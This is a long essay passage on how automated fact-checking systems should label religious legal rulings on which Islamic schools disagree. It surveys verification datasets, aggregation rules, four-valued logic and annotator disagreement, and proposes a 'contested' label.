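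The difference appears when someone changes schools. Suppose a Hanafi says at twenty, "Joining the congregation is not an individual obligation," and by thirty follows the Hanbali school. A contextualist would say that his earlier statement was about Hanafi standards and is still true. On Kölbel's view, he can now call his earlier belief false, although it was not a mistake when he held it. MacFarlane (2021), in *Baghramian and Coliva, Relativism*, sets out one rule that entitled him to make the statement at twenty and another that requires him to withdraw it now.

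The way schools of law recognise one another does not favour relativism over realism. It fits MacFarlane's relativist account, in which each party can accept that the other was within their rights to make a claim while still calling the claim inaccurate. But it also fits realism, because a believer in takhti'a can respect a qualified opponent whom he thinks mistaken.

The analogy with taste also has a weakness, because jurists support their rulings with scripture that the other schools accept. MacFarlane remarks that people call jokes funny without being able to show that their sense of humour is the right one. Philosophers have questioned the theories themselves. Dugas doubts that Kölbel's relativism explains disagreement any better than contextualism does, and Marques, in *Relative Correctness*, argues that nobody can make sense of the commitments that speakers would take on under MacFarlane's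 theory.

### Expressivism

Expressivists deny that the bare ruling states a fact. On A. J. Ayer's view, a moral statement only expresses a preference or feeling, so two people with opposite preferences do not disagree about its truth. Simon Blackburn's more sophisticated version allows such judgements to contradict one another. Kölbel replies that the argument against faultless disagreement can then be restated without the word "true". If group prayer is not an individual obligation, it is a mistake to judge that it is one, and the rest of the argument follows.

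Expressivism also poorly describes what jurists think they are doing. In a Hanbali manual, the jurist derives the ruling from a verse, and a reader can accept or reject the derivation. Much of the text a verifier would retrieve is argument about evidence, though an expressivist can still say that the final "ought" expresses a commitment to live by the result.

### Which label each account favours

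The table applies each account to the claim "praying in congregation is an individual obligation", except in the Talmudic row, which uses a ruling disputed between Beit Hillel and Beit Shammai. The table also includes the proposed label "contested" alongside the existing ones.

| Account | Who holds it | Label for the bare ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Realism, including takhti'a | Al-Amidi, al-Tusi, al-Hilli | "Supported" or "refuted" in principle; NEI if the evidence does not settle which |
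| Radical taswib | Al-Baqillani, the later al-Ghazali | "Contested", or a separate verdict for each mujtahid |
| "These and those" | The Talmud at Eruvin 13b | As accepted law, "supported" for Beit Hillel's ruling and "refuted" for Beit Shammai's |
| Detached statements | Raz; McBride offers an analysis | "Supported" if addressed to a Hanbali from the Hanbali point of view |
| Contextualism | DeRose, for claims about knowledge | The verdict of the speaker's school; NEI if the school is unknown |
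| Relativism to the believer's perspective | Kölbel | A verdict for each perspective |
| Relativism to the assessor | MacFarlane | The verdict of the assessor's school; none if the verifier has no school |
| Expressivism | Ayer, Blackburn | No factual label |

The accounts disagree considerably about the bare ruling, but all of them can treat the attributed claim as true or false in the ordinary way. A realist who thinks the Hanbalis are wrong can still agree that they teach an individual obligation. For a contextualist, the attribution states the standard that the bare ruling left out. A relativist can assess the attributed claim from any school's standpoint and get the same result, because it concerns the content of Hanbali law. MacFarlane similarly says that someone can call a claim inaccurate and also accept that it is accurate as assessed from another person's context. An expressivist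 can read the attributed claim as describing what Hanbali jurists require without expressing any commitment to obey them.

A verifier can therefore check an attributed claim without settling the philosophical dispute. It may still need to specify whose opinion within the school the claim describes, but a historian of law faces the same problem.

### Is a single verdict a category mistake?

A critic of the existing labels could argue that "supported" and "refuted" are not just hard to choose between for a bare ruling but are the wrong kind of description for it. This would make a single verdict a category mistake, like asking how much the number seven weighs. The argument needs four premises:

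1. A ruling is correct or incorrect only by the standards of some position.
2. A bare ruling names no position, and its context does not supply one.
3. Recognised positions give incompatible answers to it.
4. "Supported" and "refuted" present a ruling as correct or incorrect without reference to a position.

Al-Ghazali comes close to the first premise. He says that jurists are wrong to think of "licit" and "illicit" as qualities of things themselves, and he concludes that the same thing can be licit for one person and illicit for another. But his remark is about uncertain rulings, and he never says that every judgement about right and wrong depends on a school.

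A realist believer would reject the first premise. A Hanbali who accepts takhti'a thinks that group prayer is an individual obligation because God made it one. He sees his school's methods as the best way to discover this, but he doesn't think they make it true. If he is right, "supported" correctly describes the ruling, and a Shafi'i who rejects it is wrong. The critic cannot refute him by pointing out that the schools disagree, since people also disagree about questions that have one answer.

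He can accept the second premise, that the ruling names no school, but he will deny that anything is missing. In his view, God's law applies to everyone, so the sentence is complete. A contextualist may also challenge this premise in particular cases, because a preceding question or a book's title can make the school clear.

The realist accepts the third premise as a report of what the schools teach. The premise matters less to the argument than it seems to, because if the other premises are true, a single verdict is a category mistake even for a ruling on which every school agrees. The critic could reply that leaving out the school is harmless when all the schools give the same answer, but then the objection to a single verdict is partly practical.

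Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how people use the labels. It fails for a verdict such as "supported by this Hanbali manual", which refers to a position, and holds only for a system that omits the source. A realist could agree that such a system's verdicts don't refer to a position and still see no category mistake in them.

The argument therefore works for someone who already accepts al-Ghazali's view or a form of relativism, but it gives a realist no reason to change his mind. A weaker argument is more likely to persuade both. To support or refute the bare ruling, a verifier would have to choose between the schools, whose manuals record incompatible conclusions and provide no neutral way to decide between them. Most believers in a single correct answer also thought that nobody could be certain of it. A committed Hanbali may reply that the scriptural evidence is decisive, but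 weighing that evidence requires a qualified jurist, and a program that compares a sentence with a manual has not weighed it. A realist can agree to withholding a verdict for this reason, because doing so leaves open whether a correct answer exists.

### Hard cases

Some claims inside a religion are about events. Hanafi jurists base their ruling on the Prophet's constant practice of praying in a group, and whether he did so is a historical question, even for someone who thinks the resulting duty varies by school. Christians and most Muslims disagree about whether Jesus died on the cross, but both sides think the answer is the same for everyone. Historical evidence should decide the label for such a claim, and "not enough information" is right if the evidence can't settle it. "Contested" would be a poor label because it is meant for claims about what is required, permitted or good.

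A ruling can also rest on a false belief about the world. For example, a jurist might forbid a drink because the law forbids intoxicants and he wrongly believes the drink is one. Even al-Ghazali allows for error here, because he distinguishes working out the reason for a ruling, which may have no predetermined answer, from checking whether that reason applies to a case, which does have one. Kölbel similarly allows that a disagreement about taste involves a mistake if one person has misremembered the facts.

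A verifier should split this example into separate claims. "The drink intoxicates" is refuted, while "the jurist forbids the drink" remains supported. The unattributed claim "the drink is forbidden" has lost its stated justification but is not refuted, since the jurist or his school may have another reason. Al-Ghazali's court example shows that a procedure can be sound even if its evidence is false. A judge who hears two acceptable witnesses may doubt their honesty and still be certain that the law requires him to rule on their testimony. If they lied, he followed the law correctly even though the event they described did not happen.

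No Sunni school holds that praying in congregation is forbidden. A crude relativism would still make that ruling true for anyone who sincerely adopted a suitable standard. Kölbel avoids part of this problem by holding that rules limit which perspectives a person can have. Taswib is stricter, covering only qualified jurists whose answers have evidence behind them. If the evidence store held all four schools' manuals, a verifier could safely label the claim "refuted", because the schools agree that group prayer is good, and a realist would have no reason to object.

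If no school has considered a question, the right label for a claim about it is "not enough information", because the verifier has nothing to support or refute the claim with. A realist would say that the answer exists but nobody has found it, while al-Ghazali would say that there is no ruling until a mujtahid reaches one, but the label is the same on both views.

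## Labels already added for disputed, undecidable and opinion claims

Several fact-checking datasets published since FEVER have a fourth label for conflicting evidence. Other systems have a label for claims that a search could not settle, or a filter that removes opinions before checking starts. These datasets and systems were designed for climate science, politics and chatbot answers rather than schools of law, but a verifier built on them would still have to label or filter out a claim like "praying in congregation is an individual obligation".

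### Disputed claims about the climate

*CLIMATE-FEVER* (Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) contains 1,535 claims about climate change collected from the internet. For each claim, a program fetched five relevant sentences from Wikipedia, and at least two annotators marked each sentence as supporting the claim, refuting it or giving too little information. Each sentence received the majority label, and a tie counted as too little information. If at least one sentence supported the claim and at least one refuted it, the claim was labelled "disputed". There were 153 disputed claims, almost 10% of the dataset.

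The rule relies on sentence labels that annotators often disagreed about, and one doubtful label can turn a supported claim into a disputed one. The annotators' average agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.334, and in one batch it was only 0.091.

A claim can also become disputed because its evidence covers different periods. One claim in the dataset is that carbon dioxide levels rose 200 to 1,000 years after temperatures did. The supporting sentence is about the ice ages, and the refuting sentence is about recent warming, where the delay is five months. Both sentences could be true, and the claim would no longer be disputed if it specified the period. A ruling that doesn't name its school is incomplete in a similar way.

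Diggelmann and colleagues consider disputed claims especially useful because FEVER has none, and they kept these claims in the published dataset. But they excluded them when testing a verifier trained on FEVER, to match FEVER's evaluation. The test therefore could not measure how well the verifier recognises disputes. The verifier labelled 38.78% of the remaining claims correctly, compared with about 78% on FEVER.

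Under the CLIMATE-FEVER rule, the bare ruling is labelled disputed if the five evidence sentences include a Hanbali one in favour and a Shafi'i one against. This label describes the evidence better than any of FEVER's three. But if all five sentences come from Hanbali books, the ruling is labelled supported. If annotators also followed FEVER's guideline on Shakira's citizenship, they would count only the Hanbali sentence and label the ruling supported, even if the evidence included every school.

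### Conflicting evidence and cherry-picking

*AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) is a dataset of 4,568 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. Annotators broke each investigation into questions and answers, supported each answer with a web page, and gave the claim one of four labels. Three of the labels resemble FEVER's. The fourth, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out important context. It applies to 6.4% of the claims in the training set, 7.6% in the development set and 6.3% in the test set.

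For example, a politician claimed that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. Emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to about 6,472 million in 2017, then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. The claim gets the fourth label because it mentions the fall and not the rise, even though the figures don't contradict each other.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues justify the label by noting that sources may interpret events differently and so "legitimately disagree". This nearly describes the schools of law, but the researchers mean disagreement about events. They also discarded claims that were personal opinions, and it is hard to say whether their annotators would have counted a religious ruling as one.

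If the ruling stayed in, it could get the fourth label either because the schools' manuals disagree about it or because a speaker who presents the Hanbali ruling as the whole of Islamic law leaves out context. The second reason depends on the audience. A Hanbali teacher who says the same words to Hanbali students leaves out nothing they need, but the shared label would mark the sentence the same way as the politician's claim about emissions.

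Other parts of the AVeriTeC design suit rulings better than the label does. Before looking for evidence, annotators rewrote each claim to make sense on its own, for example by adding the country to "unemployment is rising". An annotator could add "in the Hanbali school" at the same stage. The dataset also records who made each claim, which might identify the school, and includes a written explanation of each verdict. Readers could learn from the explanation how the schools differ, but a program that counts labels would not use it.

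### The cost of ignoring the label

Developers have little reason to make a verifier good at recognising conflict, because few test claims are labelled as conflicting. In *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 21 teams competed on the original test set and 1,215 newer claims, of which 4.1% had the conflict label. Across both sets, about 113 of roughly 2,200 claims had the label, so a team that never used it could lose at most about five percentage points.

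In practice the loss was much smaller. A verdict earned credit only if the label was correct and the system had found adequate evidence. The winning system scored 63% overall but only 19% on conflicting claims, so those claims contributed about one point to its total. The best score on conflicting claims was 21%, and the average was 6%. One team, Papelo, stopped its system from using "conflicting evidence" or "not enough evidence" because its language model chose them too often, and it still finished fifth.

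Ignoring the conflict label can raise a verifier's accuracy, because using it helps only if it is right more often than the label the verifier would otherwise have chosen. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues gave their baseline the annotators' evidence, only 10% of its conflict verdicts were right. Its F1 score for the label, which combines that precision with the share of conflicting claims it found, was 0.15, so it found about 30% of them. In a test set with 63 conflicting claims per thousand, it would use the label about 190 times per thousand claims and be right about 19 times. If its second choice were right for a fifth of those 190 claims, dropping the label would raise the number of correct verdicts among them from 19 to 38, which would add 1.9 percentage points to overall accuracy.

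Many of the mistakes came from the baseline's rule, which returned "conflicting evidence" whenever one answer seemed to support the claim and another seemed to refute it. Answers that merely added context to a true claim often looked like refutations. A comparative book of Islamic law is full of such context, including exceptions for illness and travel, so a verifier with this rule might find a conflict even in a ruling that all the schools share.

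Later competitions offered even less reward for getting the label right. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports that conflicting claims made up 1.7% of that year's 1,000 test claims, and claims without enough evidence made up 4.2%. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reports that no system in that competition scored above 0.1 on either class. With only 17 conflicting claims, this means that no system got credit for more than one of them. The best scores in the 2024 competition were higher, at 0.21 on conflicting claims and 0.31 on claims without enough evidence. In *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026), every system again scored close to zero on both.

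Systems that miss a conflict tend to answer "refuted". After the 2024 competition, members of the teams read samples of the evidence the systems had retrieved and chose their own labels. Where they considered the evidence conflicting, the systems had answered "refuted" 53.6% of the time and "conflicting evidence" 35.7%. The sample was small, but the pattern is plausible because about two-thirds of AVeriTeC claims are false, which makes "refuted" a sensible guess when a system is uncertain. If a system did the same with a bare ruling, it would label one school's position false when the schools disagree.

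The 2024 results also cover "position statements", which resemble attributed rulings. These claims report that a person or organisation holds a certain view, though not necessarily in their exact words. Systems averaged 0.24 on them, compared with 0.31 on direct quotations. A verifier can therefore check an attributed claim, but not always easily, because a text may imply a position without stating it.

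### Keeping a conflict or settling it

Recent systems handle conflicting evidence differently. *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model trained to decide when to search the web, which pages to read and when to give a verdict. It keeps a separate label for conflict, with a narrower definition than AVeriTeC's. The label applies only when credible, directly relevant evidence both supports and contradicts the claim and there is no sufficient basis for resolving the conflict. The bare ruling fits this definition well. The model is also instructed to look for evidence on both sides, so after finding a Hanbali text, it is more likely to find a Shafi'i one than a program that searches only for the claim's own words would be.

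Wang and colleagues merged the labels "conflicting", "disputed" and "misleading" into one to test the model on several datasets. Its F1 score for that label, out of 100, was 75.9 on QuanTemp++, a dataset of claims involving numbers and dates, but 26.4 on AVeriTeC and 16.2 on CLIMATE-FEVER. QuanTemp++ supplied 1,523 of the 1,717 conflicting claims used in the last stage of training, while CLIMATE-FEVER supplied none. The model may have learned to recognise conflict in numerical claims but not elsewhere, so it might not recognise a disagreement between jurists.

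The same experiments show how accuracy can hide the problem. On AVeriTeC, GPT-5.4 with web search had the highest accuracy, at 77.0%, but an F1 of only 3.3 for the conflict label. OpenFC was slightly less accurate, at 75.4%, but had a higher macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the labels and so gives a rare label as much weight as a common one.

*CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) settles conflicts instead. Its problem definition has FEVER's three labels, but its algorithm returns only "supported" or "refuted". A language model first classifies each piece of evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it or irrelevant. It then scores the evidence from 0 to 1 on how directly it addresses the claim, how well details such as names and dates match, how reliable the source seems and how much information it contains. The average of the four scores is the evidence's weight. The program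 adds up the weights on each side and returns the verdict with the higher total, or "refuted" if they tie. Insufficient evidence also leads to "refuted", and further checks can change "supported" to "refuted" but not the reverse.

This makes sense for the material CoVer was built for, posts on the social network X and the notes users write to correct them. A false headline deserves less weight than a statement from the journal it misreports. On posts with opposing notes, CoVer was right 86.0% of the time, although the correct label for 81.5% of those posts was "refuted". But four manuals that each describe their own school accurately would all deserve high scores, so the result would depend on how many passages the verifier had retrieved from each school.

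Pavlíček's team was more cautious. If a verifier judges that some passages support a claim and others refute it, their program accepts only "conflicting evidence" as a verdict and replaces any other with "not enough information". FEVER has no label for conflicting evidence, so on datasets that use its labels, the program replaces that verdict with "not enough information" too.

The table shows the results of applying these rules by hand to the bare ruling, assuming that the passages are of equal quality, the verifier reads each one correctly, and a different ruling counts as a refutation.

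| Passages retrieved | Rule in CLIMATE-FEVER and the AVeriTeC baseline | CoVer | Pavlíček and colleagues, with FEVER's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Hanbali | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| One Hanbali, one Shafi'i | Disputed or conflicting | Refuted | NEI |
| One from each of the four schools | Disputed or conflicting | Refuted | NEI |
| Four Hanbali, one Shafi'i | Disputed or conflicting | Supported | NEI |
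| None relevant | NEI | Refuted | NEI |

A conflict label is the most stable verdict once the evidence includes a second school, because it does not depend on how many passages support each side. CoVer's verdict changes when three more Hanbali passages are added, although they add no information about what the other schools teach. Abstaining avoids taking sides, but it gives a well-documented disagreement the same label as a question on which the verifier found no evidence.

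Zhang and colleagues also tried a version with a "partially supported" label for claims that have both correct and incorrect parts. That label would not help here, because "praying in congregation is an individual obligation" is a single claim that one school fully accepts and the others fully reject.

### Undecidable and inconclusive claims

Some systems for checking language models' answers use labels that describe the outcome of the search for evidence. *FactBench* (2024), a benchmark built from questions people asked chatbots, uses web evidence to label each statement in an answer "supported", "unsupported" or "undecidable". *DeepFact* (2026), on checking long research reports, uses the label "inconclusive".

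Either word would fairly describe a search that returned one Hanbali and one Shafi'i manual with no basis for choosing between them, a search that returned nothing, or a search that returned only a page too vague to use. A developer who sees "undecidable" beside a ruling therefore cannot tell whether to add books to the evidence store or to have the model name a school.

"Undecidable" could also mislead a reader into thinking the question has no ruling, when Hanbali and Shafi'i jurists have each decided it. The verifier cannot decide which of them to follow, but a worshipper who already belongs to a school does not need it to.

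### Filters that remove opinions

A system can decline to check a ruling instead of labelling it. *Factcheck-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for programs that check chatbot answers, separates factual claims from opinions and from sentences that make no claim. *AFaCTA* (Ni, Shi and colleagues, 2024) counts a sentence as factual if it states something verifiable, even if it also contains an opinion. In *VeriScore* (2024), Song, Kim and Iyyer tell the program that extracts claims to leave out opinions, suggestions, advice and instructions.

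SAFE, which Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), removes claims that are irrelevant to the user's question but has no separate test for opinions. It would check a relevant ruling by web search and label it either supported or not supported.

Whether an opinion filter removes a ruling depends largely on its wording. "Praying in congregation is an individual obligation" would probably pass because it reads like a fact. "You should pray in congregation" looks like advice, so VeriScore's instructions would exclude it, even though a worshipper might take the two sentences to mean nearly the same thing. "In the Hanbali opinion, praying in congregation is an individual obligation" should pass because anyone can look up what the Hanbalis teach. But jurists use "opinion" to mean a reasoned legal position, so a filter triggered by the word could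 remove this sentence, the easiest of the three to check.

There is a reasonable case for removing bare rulings, because their verdicts depend on which books the verifier consults, and an arbitrary verdict may harm a score more than no verdict. But errors about religion then go unchecked. Suppose an answer makes four correct statements about the history of a mosque, then wrongly says that the Hanafi school makes group prayer an individual obligation. If the filter removes the last statement as religious opinion, the answer scores four out of four. If the filter keeps it, the answer scores four out of five, and a Hanafi reader is not misled about his own school's law.

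A better filter would let through any claim about what a school teaches, including comparisons and claims of consensus, and hold back only rulings that name no school. Even this filter would hold back "praying in congregation is forbidden", although a verifier could refute it from the four schools' manuals. The filter runs before the verifier checks any evidence, so it cannot select claims by whether the evidence refutes them.

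### Belnap's four values

In *A Useful Four-Valued Logic* (1977), the logician Nuel Belnap described a more general way to handle sources that contradict one another. He imagined a computer that answers questions using information from several people, who may disagree. For any statement, they may have told the computer "true", "false", both or neither. These four values correspond closely to "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" and "not enough information".

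Each value can be written as a pair of digits. The first is 1 if some source affirms the statement, and the second is 1 if some source denies it. "Supported" is (1, 0), "refuted" is (0, 1), "both" is (1, 1) and "neither" is (0, 0). Negating a statement swaps its digits. With manuals from all four schools as sources, the bare ruling is (1, 1), and so is its denial. This avoids the contradiction that arose with two labels, where a ruling and its denial could both be labeled false.

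Belnap's logic also keeps a contradiction, such as the disagreement about prayer, from affecting unrelated statements. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a computer that accepted both a Hanbali and a Shafi'i manual could prove that the Los Angeles riots took place in June.

The difficulty comes when the computer combines rulings. It marks "A and B" as affirmed if both A and B have a 1 in the first place, and as denied if either has a 1 in the second. Let A be "group prayer is an individual obligation" and B "group prayer is a communal obligation", treated as incompatible as before. The Hanbalis affirm A and deny B, while the Shafi'is do the reverse, so both statements are (1, 1). "A and B" is therefore also (1, 1). The computer has combined the Hanbalis' affirmation of A with the Shafi'is' affirmation of B, and so counts "A and B" as affirmed by some source, although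 no school teaches that group prayer is both.

The verifier would have avoided the mistake if it had kept a separate value for each school. "A and B" is false by Hanbali standards because B is false, and false by Shafi'i standards because A is false. It is also false on the main Hanafi and Maliki ruling, which makes group prayer a confirmed sunna. All four schools reject the combination, so the verifier could refute it. Belnap's values soundly record what the computer has been told but not who told it, and readers need to know the source of a ruling.

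### Conflicting evidence and disagreement between schools

When *Salat al-Jama'ah* and the other sources disagree about the Shafi'i ruling, the evidence really does conflict, because at least one account of the school must be wrong or incomplete. "Conflicting evidence" is therefore a good label for the attributed claim "In the Shafi'i school, congregational prayer is a communal obligation" until more Shafi'i books settle the question.

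The Hanbali and Shafi'i manuals can each be an accurate account of their own school. They conflict only when a verifier removes the schools' names and treats the two texts as evidence on a single question.

A realist might answer that there is a single question, what God requires, and that the manuals are expert testimony about it. On this view, "conflicting evidence" is accurate for the bare ruling too. But the label would still omit that the experts divide along the lines of established schools that recognise one another. A jury that hears two doctors disagree about a cause of death expects one of them to be mistaken and may ask for a third, whereas a Shafi'i who learns that Hanbalis disagree with him does not usually look for another school to settle the question.

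The two cases also call for different fixes. If sources disagree about what the Shafi'is teach, the developer needs to give the verifier better sources. If the sources are clear and the schools differ, the developer needs to make the answering model name the school whose ruling it gives. A label for conflicting evidence covers both cases, along with outdated figures, mismatched dates and politicians who mention only half the record, so the developer cannot tell from the label which fix is needed.

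## A "contested" label: definition, evidence and objections

A label for rulings on which schools disagree is useful only if it leaves out the outdated figures and misleading statistics that existing conflict labels also cover. "Contested" could do this by applying only to a ruling that names no school and meets three conditions:

- Incompatible answers: at least two recognised positions give answers that cannot both apply to the same person in the same circumstances.
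- Documentation: each answer appears in that position's own sources.
- Agreed facts: the positions would still disagree if they agreed on all the relevant facts.

The condition on incompatible answers adapts a test from *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), which collected 458 search queries, each with about nine web pages. Experts labelled why the pages gave different answers. Answers counted as complementary if one person could reasonably agree with all of them. For example, "CI" in police work means both "confidential informant" and "circle inspector". The answers to "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" fail this test, so they count as conflicting opinions.

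The test for calling a ruling "contested" has to be about what a person must do, because people who disagree about that can still agree that Hanbalis teach one thing and Shafi'is another.

The documentation condition keeps a verifier from treating a mistaken summary as evidence of a dispute. For example, *Salat al-Jama'ah* attributes an unusual ruling to the Shafi'is, but it is not a Shafi'i book, so it is not enough by itself to show that the school holds that view.

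The condition that the facts are agreed separates rulings from open research questions. Cattan and colleagues put "Is paracetamol more effective than placebo?" in the same category as the question about human nature, because sources conflict on both. Better trials could settle the paracetamol question but not the one about human nature. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) similarly describe disagreements about values as partly about which facts matter and how they matter.

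"Facts" here should mean only what the texts say, what happened and how the physical world works. A realist believes that God's requirements are also facts, and if the schools agreed on those, no dispute would remain. Even with this narrow meaning, a case is difficult if two schools may disagree only because one rejects a report about the Prophet as inauthentic, since whether he said the words is a historical question. "Contested" seems reasonable if the schools have different standards for accepting reports, and "conflicting evidence" if they share a standard but disagree about whether this report meets it.

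### Five test cases

| Claim | Result of applying the conditions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Praying in congregation is an individual obligation" | Meets all three | Contested |
| "The legal drinking age is 18" | The answers are compatible, because they apply in different countries | NEI until the claim names a country |
| "Paracetamol is more effective than placebo" | Agreement on the facts would end the dispute | Conflicting evidence, if studies disagree |
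| "Praying in congregation is forbidden", from one author's website | No recognised position holds it | Refuted |
| "Praying in congregation is better than praying alone" | All the schools agree | Supported |

The prayer example meets the condition on agreed facts because the schools accept the verse that Hanbalis cite and disagree only about what follows from it.

*Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a claim about the drinking age that is true for the United Kingdom and false for the United States. *GT-FENG* (Feng, 2026) extends the point to law and policy in general, where the same answer can be right under one jurisdiction, date or definition and wrong under another. A school of law could be seen as one more jurisdiction, but British and American drinking laws apply in different places, so a 19-year-old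 in London never receives contradictory instructions. Hanbali and Shafi'i jurists give conflicting rulings on the same man who prays at home near a full mosque.

Someone who thinks a school's rulings bind only its own followers will find this distinction weak. On that view the prayer claim is incomplete in the same way as a claim about the drinking age, and the speaker should add the missing school or country. But naming the Hanbali school leaves open whether the Hanbalis are right, whereas the drinking age is settled once the country is named.

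### Can a program recognise a contested ruling?

A program that assigns the label has to distinguish a disagreement about norms from a mistake in one of the sources. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues tested this in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026), using 406 of the queries that Cattan's team had collected. Each model read a query with its web pages and chose one of five descriptions: no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions or research outcomes, outdated information, or misinformation. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most accurate, at 70.0%, and its F1 score for conflicting opinions was 75.1 out of 100.

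Recognising errors was harder. Only four test queries involved misinformation, so the researchers took 96 queries without a conflict and planted a false answer in one page for each. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of these as misinformation, 28.1% as no conflict, and the remaining 19.8% as some other kind of conflict. A verifier with the same weakness could mistake one website's misquotation of a manual for a dispute between schools.

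Khatri and colleagues also tried splitting the decision into yes/no questions, including whether all the answers could be correct. Jev 1.13, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, gave "yes" an average probability of 0.81 for complementary answers and 0.69 for conflicting opinions. When the program used this question early in the decision, it classified 89 of 102 queries with conflicting opinions as complementary. The error is understandable, because two opinions can both be reasonable even if nobody could hold both. A general question about compatibility is therefore a poor way to check whether two rulings conflict.

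In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) looked for signs of normative disagreement in the way several AI agents argue. They created five agents by instructing one language model to judge posts from five viewpoints: preventing harm, understanding context, upholding community norms, protecting free expression and following the law. Each agent explained its reasoning and decided whether to keep or remove the post. They then sorted each post into one of four states, based on how similar the explanations were and whether enough agents reached the same decision. They applied this method to 600 items from a hate-speech dataset that preserves each human annotator's judgement.

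| State | Explanations | Decisions | Proposed response | Items | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent agreement | Similar | Same | Accept the decision | 24 | 0.638 |
| Divergent agreement | Different | Same | Accept it and keep the different explanations | 118 | 0.351 |
| Convergent disagreement | Similar | Different | Ask a person to decide | 76 | 0.782 |
| Divergent disagreement | Different | Different | Look for more context | 382 | 0.751 |

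Wawer and Chudziak consider convergent disagreement the most likely sign of a conflict over values. If the agents describe a post in much the same way but decide differently, they probably weigh the same considerations differently. Divergent disagreement suggests that the post is ambiguous.

Using the four states to find posts on which people strongly disagreed gave an F1 score of 0.548. A simpler measure, based only on how much the explanations differed, scored 0.503, and random guessing scored 0.401. The improvement is modest, and about 60% of the posts the four-state method flagged were not in the high-disagreement group. Human disagreement was also nearly the same for the two disagreement states, so the experiment gives little evidence that one reflects values and the other ambiguity.

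The pair's later paper, *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), repeated the experiment on 1,000 items from the same dataset. The four-state method scored 0.59, against 0.51 for the simpler measure. The advantage was similar with three language models but disappeared when all five agents had identical instructions. The agents' disagreement therefore depended on viewpoints the researchers had written for them. If a developer wrote instructions for a Hanafi, a Maliki and a Shafi'i agent but not a Hanbali one, the agents would probably agree that group prayer is not an individual obligation.

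The result is also limited because the study uses only one English dataset and takes human disagreement as its target. People can disagree about a post because their values differ, they lack context or someone was careless. Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that their method "cannot determine why humans disagree".

Schools of law also fit the four states badly. Hanbali and Hanafi jurists argue from different evidence, so a program would probably classify their explanations as different and treat a real disagreement about norms as a sign of ambiguity.

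For religious law, a verifier can avoid much of this guesswork. Given a list of recognised schools, it can retrieve each school's manuals, then record and compare their rulings. Finding a manual's ruling is ordinary fact verification, but judging whether the schools would still disagree if they agreed on the facts may require a scholar.

### Disagreement among annotators

Dataset builders have traditionally treated disagreement among annotators as noise and settled on one label by vote or discussion. Many researchers now keep the disagreement, because it can show that a question has more than one reasonable answer. This is difficult because some of the disagreement is error.

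*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to separate annotation errors from genuine disagreement. Four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, a task much like choosing among FEVER's labels. They wrote a short explanation for each label. At least a month later, they reviewed all the explanations, including their own, with names removed. A label counted as an error if everyone who had chosen it rejected their own explanation for it.

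In one example, a text said that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the sentence to check said they could cost as much as $5. One annotator had misread cents as dollars and later rejected the explanation for that label. Annotators withdrew 129 of 878 labels by rejecting explanations like this. The 500 examples still had an average of 1.5 labels each, which means that much of the disagreement did not come from mistakes.

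The same procedure could help separate misunderstandings from disagreements over rulings. A labeller who had misread a Hanbali manual would probably withdraw the label on review, while a Hanbali who knew the Shafi'i argument and rejected it would not. The procedure would miss any misunderstanding that the labeller still held a month later.

Thorne, Glockner and colleagues' fact-verification dataset, now called AmbiFC, contains disagreement both between annotators and between pieces of evidence. Its roughly 11,000 claims were rewritten by annotators from yes/no questions people had typed into a search engine. In a sample of 500, 27% concerned laws and expected behaviour, so questions about what people may or must do are common. Annotators compared each claim with sections of a Wikipedia article, and five people judged every section in which anyone found evidence. In 6,248 cases, some annotators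 thought a section supported the claim and others thought the section refuted it. For 15% of claims, one section supported the claim and another refuted it, often because the answer varied by place or time.

For the 2021 version, the researchers removed the most uncertain 5% of annotations, then used a statistical program to choose one label for each section. The alternative is a label distribution, which preserves the minority's judgement by recording the share of annotators who chose each label. If three of five annotators choose "supported" and two choose "refuted", the distribution is 0.6 and 0.4. A developer can train a verifier to predict those shares.

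A label distribution still describes the annotators the researchers recruited rather than the traditions. Suppose five Hanbalis read a Hanbali manual and label the bare ruling on group prayer. All five may choose "supported", which gives that label a share of 1.0 even though three other schools reject the claim. Replacing four of them with Hanafis who follow their own school's ruling could reduce the share to 0.2, although no school's law has changed.

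In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict whether annotators would disagree about the values behind an argument. Their best model reached an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. But every annotator in the dataset had a Western background, and the experiments used the labels of only four of them, so the models could learn only from disagreements among those four.

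Adding more annotators from the same background would not solve the problem. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides variation in labels into the effects of the item, lasting differences between annotators, and inconsistency in one annotator's work. Differences between schools would belong to the second category, but they would not appear in the data if all the annotators came from one school. "Contested" therefore has to depend on what the schools' sources teach, and disagreement among annotators can at most suggest which claims to investigate.

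### Ansari and false balance

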